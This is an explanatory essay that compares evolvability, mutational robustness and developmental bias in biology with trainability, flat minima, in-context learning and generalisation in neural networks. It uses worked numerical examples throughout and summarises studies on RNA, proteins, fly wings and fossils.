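# Evolvability in biology and the learning algorithms that emerge in trained networks

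## What evolvability means and what could correspond to it in a network

Evolvability is the capacity of a biological system to produce heritable variation that selection can turn into adaptation. Biologists use it to explain why some organisms, or some parts of them, have changed a great deal while others have hardly changed. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long the neck is. The number varies widely among birds, which allowed the flamingo to evolve its long, flexible neck. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, review many such contrasts. They cite a proposal that the number rarely varies in mammals because mutations affecting it cause harm elsewhere in the body. They also warn that differences in past selection can often explain a contrast just as well as differences in evolvability.

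Artificial neural networks also acquire their abilities through many small changes, and some can learn new tasks quickly after training. Whether this resembles evolvability depends on how the word is defined, and biologists use several definitions.

### The vocabulary of the two fields

An organism's genotype is the genetic material it inherits, and its phenotype is its set of traits. A mutation is a heritable change in the genotype. Fitness is success in surviving and reproducing, relative to others in the same environment. For example, in *Linking a mutation to survival in wild mice*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) kept deer mice in outdoor enclosures on soils of different colours. Some mice had lighter coats and carried a mutation in the Agouti gene that removes one building block from the resulting protein. The lighter coat raised fitness on sandy ground because, according to the medical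 research institute HHMI, it gave the mice an advantage against predators.

The altered gene changes how the protein binds, so the animal makes less pigment and its coat is pale. The genotype-phenotype map is the full set of such rules by which genotypes yield traits. *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model* (Draghi and Wagner, 2008) uses a version of the map simple enough to draw. Its artificial organism has two traits, so the phenotype is a point on a plane. Each of the organism's two genes is an arrow, and when the arrows are laid end to end, the tip of the second marks the phenotype. Fitness is 1/(0.01 + d), where d is the distance from the phenotype to the best possible point. Most mutations change an arrow's length, and rarer ones turn it.

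Many pairs of arrows lead to the same point, so two organisms can have the same phenotype but differ in evolvability. Suppose an organism is at (0.5, 0.5) and the environment shifts the optimum to (0.8, 0.5), leaving the organism with a fitness of about 3.2. If one of its arrows runs along the first axis and the other along the second, a single mutation that lengthens the first arrow by 0.3 reaches the optimum exactly and raises fitness to 100. If both arrows instead point along the diagonal, the organism starts with the same phenotype and fitness, but changes in arrow length can only move it along the diagonal. The best point it can reach that way is (0.65, 0.65), where its fitness is about 4.5. Improving further requires one of the rare mutations that turn an arrow.

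A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input-output behaviour is the output it gives for each possible input. The loss is a number that measures how far those outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by it. If w is 1, the input 2 gives the output 2. If the desired output is 6 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is −16, so raising w slightly lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises w by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. Large language models have billions of weights, but the procedure is essentially the same.

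A network's weights correspond most naturally to genotype, its input-output behaviour to phenotype, and low loss to high fitness. The architecture then corresponds to the genotype-phenotype map, because it determines how weights produce behaviour. The analogy is inexact in at least one way, because mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas gradient descent computes each step from the loss.

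### What biologists mean by evolvability

In *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, Crother and Murray (2019) trace the word "evolvability" to a 1931 essay by the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who listed it among nine characteristics of living things, although some writers credit the biologist Richard Dawkins with coining it in the late 1980s. For decades it meant little more than the ability to evolve. Computing researchers adopted the word early. Crother and Murray found it in 154 papers from the 1980s, of which they class only four as strictly about biology and the rest as machine learning. Dawkins came to the subject through a computer program that grew artificial creatures, after noticing that some of its artificial embryologies produced certain shapes easily and others hardly at all. From then on, the question was how well a system can evolve, not just whether it can.

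The most measurable sense of the word concerns the heritable variation that a population holds now. Here the starting point is an equation named after the geneticist Russell Lande:

R = V_A × β

R is the change in the average of a trait over one generation. V_A, the additive genetic variance, is the part of the variation in the trait that comes from gene variants whose effects simply add up, so that offspring inherit them whatever the context. The selection gradient β is the change in relative fitness for each unit of change in the trait. V_A on its own is useless for comparing a leg with a litter, since it comes in squared millimetres in one case and squared offspring in the other. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, therefore divide both sides by the trait's mean, m:

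R/m = (V_A/m²) × (βm)

The first factor on the right is the mean-scaled additive variance, or I_A, which the geneticist David Houle proposed in 1992 as a measure of evolvability. When βm equals 1, a one per cent change in the trait brings a one per cent change in fitness, and I_A is the proportion by which the trait's mean will shift in a generation.

Suppose that the legs of a lizard population average 50 millimetres, with an additive variance of 2.5 square millimetres. I_A is then 2.5/2,500, or 0.1 per cent. Under selection of that standard strength, the average leg grows by 0.05 millimetres in the first generation. If it keeps growing by 0.1 per cent per generation, it doubles in about 690 generations. This value is typical for length. Pélabon and colleagues tabulate medians from more than 2,600 published estimates, and the median is 0.10 per cent for measurements of length and 2.28 per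 cent for fertility. At 2.28 per cent, doubling takes about 30 generations.

Animal and plant breeders use heritability, which divides V_A by the trait's total variance instead of its squared mean. In 1,465 pairs of estimates, Hansen and colleagues found that either measure explained about one per cent of the variance in the other. Lengths have a median heritability of 0.40 and fertility one of 0.25, so heritability ranks the two traits in the opposite order from the mean-scaled measure. The measures disagree because traits with a lot of additive variance tend to have even more variance of other kinds, which increases the denominator of heritability. Whether a trait counts as "highly evolvable" therefore depends on which scale the author used.

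Species also differ greatly on the mean-scaled measure. In *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,852 estimates from 172 species of plants and animals. After allowing for differences in trait and method, they estimated that the 75th percentile of species was 9.3 times higher than the 25th, with a credible range from 3.5 to 23. Plants scored 4.7 times higher than animals. The cause is unclear. Neither mutation rate nor effective population size predicted the differences, although the data were too limited to rule either out.

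All of this describes variation already present in a population. Genetically identical bacteria have none, so their I_A is zero, yet they may adapt to an antibiotic within days because new mutations arise. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, built their account on this distinction. They use "variation" for differences that exist and "variability" for the propensity to vary. Variability, they argue, is a disposition like solubility, which sugar has even when it is dry. In this second sense, evolvability is the ability of random changes to sometimes produce an improvement, and it depends on the genotype-phenotype map.

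Their best evidence that this ability is not automatic comes from computing. In the 1950s the computer scientist Richard Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by mutating and selecting their code. He failed because almost any random change scrambled what a program did. In 1992 John Koza succeeded on hard tasks by swapping whole branches of a program's grammatical structure. Both men used variation and selection, but their results differed because of how the programs were written down and which changes were possible. Wagner and Altenberg conclude that living things must also have a suitable genotype-phenotype map, and that its origin needs explaining.

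Authors disagree on whether the definition of evolvability should require variation to be useful. Pélabon and colleagues define evolvability as the ability to produce and maintain heritable variation. Payne and Wagner (2019), in *The causes of evolvability and their evolution*, also require the variation to be adaptive. Under the looser definition, doubling the mutation rate makes an organism more evolvable even if every extra mutation is harmful. The stricter definition avoids that result but makes evolvability depend on the environment, since a variant that helps in one environment can kill in another.

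Measuring a disposition is also harder than measuring a stock. One way to measure it is to mutate a single genotype many times and record the spread of resulting phenotypes, as the simulations in *The variability of evolvability* (2025) do. Microbiologists more often let closely related strains adapt to the same environment for the same length of time and compare how much fitness each gains. *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (2025) distinguishes two reasons strains differ on such a test. New variants may appear more often in one strain, or the same mutation may have different effects in each strain because their other genes differ.

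The third sense, the broadest and hardest to define, is the capacity of a lineage to produce new kinds of organism over millions of years. Sexual reproduction and multicellularity are the standard examples, since each created new sources of variation. Proxies for this capacity include the number of species in a group and the range of their forms. Pélabon and colleagues describe an unusually clean comparison. The ancestors of the Hawaiian honeycreepers and of the Hawaiian thrushes reached the islands at about the same time, but only the honeycreepers evolved a great diversity of bills. Such matched cases are few, and even in these the two groups may have faced different selection.

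Adding up the short-term measure over more generations does not give this long-term capacity. At the rates in the table, a typical length could double in several hundred generations, yet many traits have stayed much the same for millions of years. Either something other than the present variation limits how far they change, or selection keeps reversing the changes.

### Three candidates in a network

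A single network has no counterpart to the stock of variation, because it has one set of weights rather than a population. The capacity to generate useful change corresponds to trainability, which is how quickly further training improves a network on new data or tasks. As with Draghi and Wagner's arrows, two networks can behave identically but differ in trainability. For example, a network that multiplies its input by the product of two weights, a and b, returns its input unchanged when both weights are 1, and also when a is 0.1 and b is 10. For a given error and step size, a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second network's behaviour changes about fifty times as much. Whether that is an advantage depends on the step size, because a large step will overshoot.

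In-context learning is when a network gets better at a task from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a large language model that is shown several film reviews, each tagged with one of two made-up labels, will often label the next review correctly. Nothing like a genotype has changed, so in-context learning is closer to plasticity than to evolvability. Plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in response to environmental cues.

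Generalisation to new inputs is the simplest candidate. A network trained on photographs of cats can recognise a cat in a new photograph without further training or examples. The biological equivalent is an organism whose existing traits already suit a new habitat, so evolution seems unnecessary there. However, Leslie Valiant's computational theory of evolvability treats evolution as a form of learning, which brings generalisation and evolvability closer together.

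These properties are easy to confuse because a large language model may have all three. Small networks built by hand can have exactly one. Suppose the task is to add 3 to a whole number below 100, with training examples only for the numbers 0 to 9, and later changes to adding 5.

- A formula network outputs x + 3 + ab, where a and b are its only weights and both are zero. It generalises perfectly: given 57, it answers 60. But the slope of the loss with respect to a is proportional to b, and the other way round, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent can never move it to the new task. Worked examples in the input make no difference to its answer.
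- A table network has a separate weight for each number and outputs that weight. Asked about 57, it gives whatever value the weight started with. When the task changes, though, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 corrects each entry for which it receives an example. It is trainable and nothing else.
- A copying network searches the worked examples in its input for the number in question and outputs the answer given there, or zero if it finds none. Its only weights are another stuck pair like a and b. Shown that 4 goes with 9, it answers 9 for 4, so it handles the new task at once without any training. For a number missing from the examples it is helpless.

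The copying network complicates the separation because it has to handle new lists of examples, which is also generalisation in a broad sense. The separation holds only if generalisation means answering new cases of the trained task unaided.

Training lowers the loss on the current data, and the three properties relate to that loss differently. In-context learning can lower it directly if the training inputs contain useful examples. The link to generalisation is less straightforward, because a memorised answer scores as well as a general rule on the training examples. Trainability helps only in future training. Evolutionary biologists face the same difficulty, because selection acts on organisms alive now, while the benefits of evolvability come later. Some appeal to lineage selection, in which some lines of descent survive better than others. Draghi and Wagner reply that the future may be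 partly predictable, and that what matters is how well past environments predict later ones. For networks, the question is which of the three properties training favours, and how.

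## Mutational robustness and flat regions of the loss

Mutational robustness is the tendency of a phenotype to stay the same when the genotype mutates. It can limit evolvability, because selection has little variation to act on when most mutations change nothing, and an organism that no mutation could alter would never adapt. But robust molecules sometimes adapt faster than fragile ones, partly because a mutation with no visible effect can still change what the next mutation does.

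### Robust sequences and robust structures

Much of the work on this puzzle uses RNA, a chain molecule whose links, called nucleotides, come in four kinds. The chain folds back on itself, and a computer can predict from the sequence which links will pair up. The sequence serves as the genotype and the folded structure as the phenotype. The number of possible sequences of length n is 4ⁿ, but the number of structures grows only as about 1.8ⁿ, so a typical structure has a great many sequences. Single mutations often connect these sequences into a neutral network, a set of genotypes with the same phenotype. A population can move through it without ever losing the structure. (The term has nothing to do with artificial neural networks.)

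In *Robustness and evolvability*, the biologist Andreas Wagner (2008) argued that the paradox comes from confusing two levels. He studied sequences of 30 nucleotides, each with 90 neighbours that differ from it by one mutation.

| Level | Robustness | Evolvability | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype (one sequence) | Share of its neighbours with the same structure | Number of different new structures among its neighbours | −0.64 |
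| Phenotype (one structure) | Average of that share over all sequences with the structure | Number of different new structures next to any of those sequences | +0.55 |

A robust sequence has fewer new structures next to it, but robust structures tend to have far larger neutral networks, and different parts of a network border on different structures. When Wagner sampled 100 sequences from one network, they typically had 60 per cent as many distinct structures around them as they would have had with no overlap. The figure would have been 1 per cent if all 100 had shared the same neighbouring structures.

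The positive correlation is partly built into the method. Wagner could not list whole networks, so he estimated a structure's evolvability by multiplying the count from his sample by the structure's frequency, which correlates with robustness at 0.64. His simulations of evolving populations avoid this problem. He started each population with 500 identical sequences, mutated every sequence once per generation and replaced any that lost the structure. After ten generations, populations with a common, robust structure had an average of 2,118 different structures within one mutation, compared with 874 for populations with a rare, fragile one. More mutants survived in the robust populations, so those populations spread further across their networks.

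Having more structures nearby did not help sequences reach distant ones. Wagner also ran random walks towards arbitrary target structures, and the robustness of the starting sequence barely affected how long they took. The median walk passed through 63 structures, so the properties of the starting point soon stopped mattering.

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness speeds up adaptation and when it slows it down. In their model, a fraction q of mutations is neutral, so q measures robustness. Any other mutation changes the organism's phenotype to one of the K within its reach, out of P alternatives. A neutral mutation redraws those K phenotypes at random. At first all the alternatives are lethal. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the best.

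Unless some organisms already have the new phenotype within reach, adaptation takes two mutations: a neutral one that brings it within reach and another that produces it. With K = 5 and P = 100, the chances per mutation are:

| Robustness q | Comes within reach (q × K/P) | Then produces the phenotype ((1 − q)/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 2% |

Adaptation is fastest at intermediate robustness, because a fragile population rarely gets within one mutation of a better phenotype, and a very robust one rarely makes that mutation. If the number of phenotypes an organism can reach by mutation (K) equals the total number (P), robustness only delays adaptation. For simulated RNA of 40 nucleotides, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19 and P is over 60,000, a gap large enough for robustness to help. In the model, robustness is more likely to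 slow adaptation when the population is larger or the mutation rate is higher, presumably because some members are already one mutation away from the better phenotype.

### How populations become robust

Populations can become robust to mutations without any selection for future adaptability. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) analyses a population on a neutral network, where all genotypes reproduce equally well. Mutants that leave the network mostly die out. Genotypes with many neutral neighbours lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so they become more common.

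Suppose the network is a chain of three genotypes: A can mutate into B, B into A or C, and C into B. Their numbers of neutral neighbours are 1, 2 and 1, and the plain average is 4/3, or 1.33. The adjacency matrix records which genotypes are neighbours, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. Its rows here are 0 1 0, 1 0 1 and 0 1 0. Let d be the mean number of neutral neighbours in the population. Once the population has settled, d times the share of any genotype equals the sum of its neighbours' shares. If a is the share of A, and by symmetry also of C, and b is the share of B, then:

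d × a = b

d × b = 2a

So d² = 2, and d is about 1.41. This is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, where an eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies some list of numbers without changing their proportions. About 41 per cent of the population ends up at B and 29 per cent at each end. In any connected neutral network, the mean number of neutral neighbours in the population likewise approaches the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, whatever the mutation rate or the strength of selection.

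Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the rule on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences with the same structure. The sequences had 12.0 neutral neighbours on average, and the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix was 15.7. Simulated populations of 10,000 converged to an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours from both robust and fragile starting points. The effect requires many mutants to be present at once. When population size times mutation rate was below 1, the average stayed near 12.0, because such a population consists of nearly identical individuals that move over the network together and spend equal time at each sequence.

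Laboratory work supports the role of population size. In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) evolved cytochrome P450 proteins under the same selection and mutation rate in populations of different sizes. Proteins from the larger population tended to become more robust and more stable. Robustness to mutation may also be a side effect of coping with the environment. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* reports that inactivating a yeast gene generally has similar effects on robustness to mutations, to the environment and to chance fluctuations.

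At high mutation rates, robustness can outweigh faster reproduction. If a virus makes 10 copies of itself and 30 per cent still work, it leaves three working copies. A slower virus that makes 8 copies, half of which work, leaves four. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winner occupies a lower but broader peak of fitness. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, confirmed the effect with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus.

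### Hidden variation and tolerance in the laboratory

Cryptic variation consists of genetic differences that have no effect until the environment or other genes change. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a well-known case in fruit flies. Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, masks many mutations, and stress exposes them as various altered body forms.

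Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, tested whether cryptic variation speeds up adaptation by evolving an RNA molecule that cuts other RNA. For ten generations they added about one mutation per molecule per generation to two lines, and kept only molecules that could still do the original job. Activity did not change significantly, although by the end fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled molecules were free of mutations. They then changed the target by replacing an oxygen atom with a sulphur atom at the bond that the enzyme cuts. A third line started on this new task from the original, almost uniform population.

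Through the fifth generation, activity rose by 19.5 and 15.5 per cent per generation in the two lines with cryptic variation, and by 2.5 per cent in the third. One successful genotype combined four mutations and cut the new target more than twice as fast as the original enzyme. None of the four had significantly helped with the old task, and one had significantly harmed it. Hayden and colleagues did not find the full combination before the switch, but many molecules already carried two or three of the mutations. These results are good evidence that cryptic variation speeds adaptation, but they do not directly show that robust enzymes evolve faster than fragile ones, because all three lines descended from the same robust enzyme.

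Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020) varied robustness indirectly in *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*. They put the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein into bacteria and evolved it for four generations under three treatments, with four populations in each. Under strong selection, only about the brightest 20 per cent of cells survived. Under weak selection, any cell that glowed above background survived. The third treatment had no selection. All the populations then went through four generations of strong selection for green fluorescence.

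The strongly selected populations turned green fastest, even though they had less genetic diversity than the weakly selected ones. The two mutations that shift the colour were also rarer in them at the start of the second phase. Mutations were so frequent that a protein with a useful change was likely to acquire a harmful one soon afterwards. Strong selection had favoured mutations that help the protein fold, and well-folding proteins tolerated harmful mutations better. One of these folding mutations raised the number of green cells by 7 per cent on its own, but by 39 per cent after Zheng and colleagues had added random mutations. On average across five such mutations, robustness accounted for more than 75 per cent of the benefit.

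Robustness thus helped by protecting useful mutations, whereas in the RNA experiment it had let hidden variation accumulate. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether strong selection would have the same advantage at low mutation rates. Selection for a new trait does not always increase robustness. *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme* (Hayden, Weikert and Wagner, 2012) found that the robustness of an RNA enzyme fell during such selection, mainly because a fragile genotype took over. Stability can also hinder new functions. *Viral protein instability enhances host-range evolvability* explains that a stable protein tolerates more mutations but is often more rigid and less able to take on the alternative shapes that some new functions need.

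### Flat minima and the paths between them

In a neural network, the closest counterpart to mutational robustness is a loss that stays low when the weights change a little. A set of weights with this property is called a flat minimum. Moving the weights a short distance s from a minimum, in a direction where the loss has curvature c, raises the loss by about ½cs². A move of 0.1 therefore adds about 0.5 to the loss if the curvature is 100, but only about 0.00005 if it is 0.01.

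A network's weights can change in as many independent directions as there are weights. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in all of these directions, and its eigenvalues make up the spectrum of curvature. Their sum, the trace, determines the average damage from a random change of a given size, so it is the nearest equivalent of mutational robustness. A network can be robust to nearly all random changes but very fragile in a few directions, and the largest eigenvalue gives the worst case.

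Low-loss paths between trained networks are the counterpart of neutral networks. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler independently found that curved paths of low loss could join image-recognition networks trained from different random starting points, a property known as mode connectivity. The earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by ab shows how such paths can arise. If the desired product is 1, then (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss, and so does every point between them on the curve ab = 1. At the midpoint of the straight line between them, (0.55, 5.5), the product is about 3, so the loss is higher.

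Moving along the curve resembles a neutral mutation, since it leaves behaviour unchanged but alters what the next step will do. For an input of 1 and squared error, the largest curvature is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (0.1, 10). A serious objection is that the two networks compute exactly the same function, yet one is 50 times sharper by this measure. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation (2026)* notes Dinh and colleagues' general version of this point, that rescaling can change flatness arbitrarily without changing what a network does. RNA largely avoids this problem because a single mutation is a natural unit of change, whereas a step in weight space has no such unit until one specifies the training method and its step size.

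A flat minimum is not necessarily easy to leave either, since the sharper of these two networks changes faster under small steps of gradient descent. But the sharper network also needs smaller steps. Near a minimum with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.02 and c = 200, the factor is −3, so each step overshoots and lands three times as far away on the other side. Gradient descent can settle only where c is below 2/η, which is 100 here.

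Training with large steps therefore favours flat regions, but through a different mechanism from the one that makes populations robust. That mechanism requires many mutants at once, some of which die, while the step-size limit applies to a single network. A single network also occupies only one point at a time, so it cannot hold cryptic variation spread along a low-loss path.

### Whether flatter networks are easier to train further

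Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that, among models with the same loss after their initial training, flatter ones do better when transferred to other tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* looks for similar links in language models after fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. When two models had almost the same loss, the flatter one scored higher in 57 to 77 per cent of pairs, depending on the setting. Across runs of different lengths, sharper models tended to do better on the task they had trained on, while flatter ones tended to do slightly better on a general test of following instructions. These correlations are modest, and they concern what a model can do after fine-tuning, not how fast it learned.

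Stronger evidence comes from deliberately training models to reach flatter regions of the loss. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some small language models with sharpness-aware minimisation and others with AdamW, a standard method. At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the slope there, and uses that slope to update the original weights. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on new data and measured how much their loss on the original kind of text increased.

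For a model with 60 million weights fine-tuned on computer code, the increase was about 0.1 with the sharpness-aware method and 0.5 with AdamW, when both had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when the models started fine-tuning with the same loss, so it did not arise only because the sharpness-aware models had learned less beforehand. Larger steps during the original training also reduced forgetting, even where they made the original model worse.

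In a model with about a billion weights, using the method only in the last phase of training reduced forgetting by 22 to 35 per cent on three datasets. It did not help on a fourth dataset, of text about music. Before fine-tuning, the flatter model averaged slightly lower on benchmarks, at 42.9 against 43.2.

Flatter networks resemble the fluorescent proteins, which could acquire a new colour more easily because they kept folding despite other changes. But Zheng and colleagues measured how fast the new trait evolved, whereas Watts and colleagues compared how much of the old ability survived once the models had learned the new task equally well. Their results show that a flatter network can learn more for a given amount of forgetting, but not that it learns faster. They also do not settle what causes loss of trainability, in which a network becomes slower to learn anything new.

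The same experiments partly answer the objection about rescaling. Watts and colleagues estimated forgetting as half the squared distance the weights moved during fine-tuning, times the curvature in the direction of that move. Rescaling the weights changes both the distance and the curvature, and the two changes cancel out. The estimate was usually somewhat higher than the forgetting they observed, and the sharpness-aware models had lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning. Two networks with the same total curvature can therefore forget very different amounts, depending on whether the new task moves their weights in a sharply curved direction or a flat one.

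## Developmental bias and the directions in which change is easy

The harm done by a change to a network's weights depends on the change's direction, and the same is true of mutations. Because of how organisms develop, mutations also produce some changes of form far more often than others, a tendency called developmental bias. *Synthetic circuits reveal how mechanisms of gene regulatory networks constrain evolution* describes a small example in the bacterium *E. coli*. Two artificial gene circuits produced the same stripe of gene activity through different mechanisms. Mutations produced different new patterns in the two circuits, because each mechanism made some patterns easy to reach and others hard.

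A constraint is the extreme case of developmental bias. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* uses "constraint" only for phenotypes that mutation cannot produce, and "bias" for differences in probability. Other biologists use "constraint" for both. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* explains that "bias" became more fashionable because "constraint" sounded purely restrictive, whereas development can also make a change easier. *The logic of monsters* notes a problem with both terms, since nobody knows what unbiased development would look like. Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, use the practical baseline that an unbiased structure would vary equally in every direction.

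Developmental bias affects which variants arise for selection to act on. If mammals with eight neck vertebrae arise but die young, selection keeps the number at seven, and development may have no bias against eight. Biologists therefore cannot identify developmental bias from the living animals in a population alone, because selection has already removed some variants.

### How selection on one trait moves another

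Lande's equation, which appeared earlier for a single trait, also covers several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the changes in the average traits over one generation, and β lists the selection gradients. G is the additive genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the additive variance of each trait, and its other entries measure how far the traits vary together. Traits often vary together because of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. For two traits, the equation becomes:

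Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In the earlier lizard example, suppose that the hind and front legs each have an additive variance of 2.5 square millimetres, with a covariance of 2 between them. Selection with a gradient of 0.02 per millimetre then has the following effects in one generation:

| What selection favours | Change in hind legs (mm) | Change in front legs (mm) |
|---|---|---|
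| Longer hind legs only | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Longer hind and front legs | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Longer hind legs, shorter front legs | +0.01 | −0.01 |

In the first row, the front legs grow longer even though their length makes no difference to fitness. The population also responds nine times faster when selection favours lengthening both pairs of legs than when it favours lengthening one pair and shortening the other. Biologists call the direction with the most genetic variance the genetic line of least resistance.

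If selection also holds the front legs at their present length, the hind legs grow by only 0.018 millimetres per generation instead of 0.05. A trait's conditional evolvability is the variance still available to it when other traits must stay fixed. In this example it is 2.5 − 2²/2.5, or 0.9 square millimetres.

G describes the variation that a population already has. The mutational matrix, M, describes the new variation that mutation adds each generation. Researchers estimate M by letting mutations accumulate in inbred lines, where selection removes few of them. M is the better guide to developmental bias, although it also reflects differences in mutation rate between genes. Mutation supplies the variation in G, while selection and chance remove it. According to *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, a simple model of the balance between mutation and selection predicts that G and the divergence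 between species will both come to have the same orientation as M.

### Fly wings and fossils

The most detailed test of that prediction used fly wings. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, recorded the positions of 12 vein junctions on more than 50,000 wings. From these positions they calculated wing size and 20 independent aspects of shape. They estimated M from 12,075 wings of two inbred strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and G from 17,323 wings of a population from Florida. They used another 21,138 wings, from 117 species and subspecies, to estimate a third matrix, R, which describes how fast species have diverged in each direction.

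The three matrices had similar patterns. On a logarithmic scale, M explained 92 per cent of the differences in R between directions of wing shape, with a slope of 1.02. A slope of 1 means that a direction with ten times the mutational variance also has ten times the divergence. M explained 98 per cent of the differences in G. When Houle and colleagues estimated M from flies with only one copy of each mutation, it explained 67 per cent of the differences in R.

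Rohner and Berger (2023), in *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution*, measured bias by comparing the left and right wings of 87 males of the black scavenger fly *Sepsis punctum*, rather than by using mutations. Both wings have the same genes and environment, so random differences between them reflect noise in development. Related species differed most in the directions with the most noise. Noise explained 77 per cent of the differences in divergence across 36 related species and subspecies. It also explained 76 per cent of the differences in Houle's M and 38 per cent of those in fruit-fly divergence, although the two fly families separated about 64 million years ago.

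Evolution can also depart from these directions. In the same flies, the changes in wing shape that temperature causes during growth did not align significantly with developmental noise, and the differences between northern and southern populations aligned with it only moderately. Both mainly involve wing width, which may affect flight in different climates.

The later study by Rohner and Berger extends the wing comparison to 933 species and about 185 million years. The correlation between M and divergence was still 0.89. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a similar match for the size of nematode embryos over 100 million years.

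Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024) found a weaker relationship in a broader survey, *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*. They combined data on living plants and animals with 589 fossil series and measured evolvability as mean-scaled additive variance, which they had to infer for fossils from the visible variation within each sample.

| Comparison | Data | Extra divergence for 1% more evolvability | Variation in divergence explained |
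|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 2,011 population averages, 33 species | 0.46% | 30% |
| Species | 676 species averages, 96 species | 0.36% | 12% |
| Fossils | 10,594 samples, 150 lineages | 0.42% | 37% |

A trait with twice the evolvability would thus differ by about 38 per cent more among populations and 28 per cent more among species. These exponents are not directly comparable with the slope of 1 for fly wings, because Holstad and colleagues measured divergence as a distance, whereas the wing studies used a variance, which is a squared distance. On the distance scale, the wings' slope of 1 would correspond to an exponent of 0.5. The studies differ more in how much of the divergence evolvability explains.

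### Why the wings change so slowly

If a shortage of variation limited evolution, species would diverge most where variation is most plentiful. But the wings have far more variation than their slow evolution requires. Houle and colleagues assumed ten generations a year, or ten million generations per million years. The average divergence over a million years equals the variation that mutation supplies in 187 generations. Random drift alone would have produced divergence more than 10,000 times faster. Artificial selection on wing shape also changes it more in tens of generations than evolution did in an average million years.

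Most of the variation might be unusable because the mutations that alter wings do harm elsewhere. When Houle and colleagues required all other measured wing traits to stay fixed, evolvability fell about tenfold, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Harmful effects outside the wing could explain the rest only if they affected every direction of wing shape to a similar degree, which Houle and colleagues consider implausible. Rohner and Berger looked for such effects in 71 genetic lines of *Sepsis punctum* and found no link between wing shape and survival, growth or reproduction, though they say the experiment could have missed subtle effects.

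A rival explanation is that past selection shaped both variation and divergence. Suppose that a wing works well only if certain veins shift together. Selection would prevent species from evolving other vein arrangements, and over time it might also favour development that rarely produces them. M would then match R without causing it. This would also explain why wings evolve slowly, since selection would keep them near a shape that works.

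Rohner and Berger favour a version of this explanation in which selection maintains suitable relations between wing size and shape. Shape changes with size in similar ways within and between species. But when they removed this common effect of size from the species data, the correlation between M and divergence fell only to 0.82, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Theoretical models also give conflicting results on how easily selection can reshape M.

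For their own data, Holstad and colleagues reject the idea that selection shaped both. Reshaping variation takes time, so the match should be at least as strong among species as among populations, but it was weaker. The strength of selection on different traits would also have to vary at least 10,000-fold. They propose instead that each trait has an optimum that fluctuates within limits, and that traits with little genetic variance lag behind. In their model, the variance of a trait's average over time is:

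D = V × r/(r + a)

The optimum returns to its central value at rate a, and the population follows the optimum at rate r, which is proportional to evolvability. If r is one ninth of a, the population shows a tenth of the optimum's variance. Making the trait nine times as evolvable raises that share to a half. Further increases matter less, because a population that already follows the optimum closely can't follow it much more closely.

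Holstad and colleagues themselves point out that this model does not fit fly wings well. In the model, populations fluctuate around a common range, which would not preserve resemblances between related species for millions of years. But in Rohner and Berger's larger data set, relatedness between families accounted for 86 per cent of the evolutionary differences among them.

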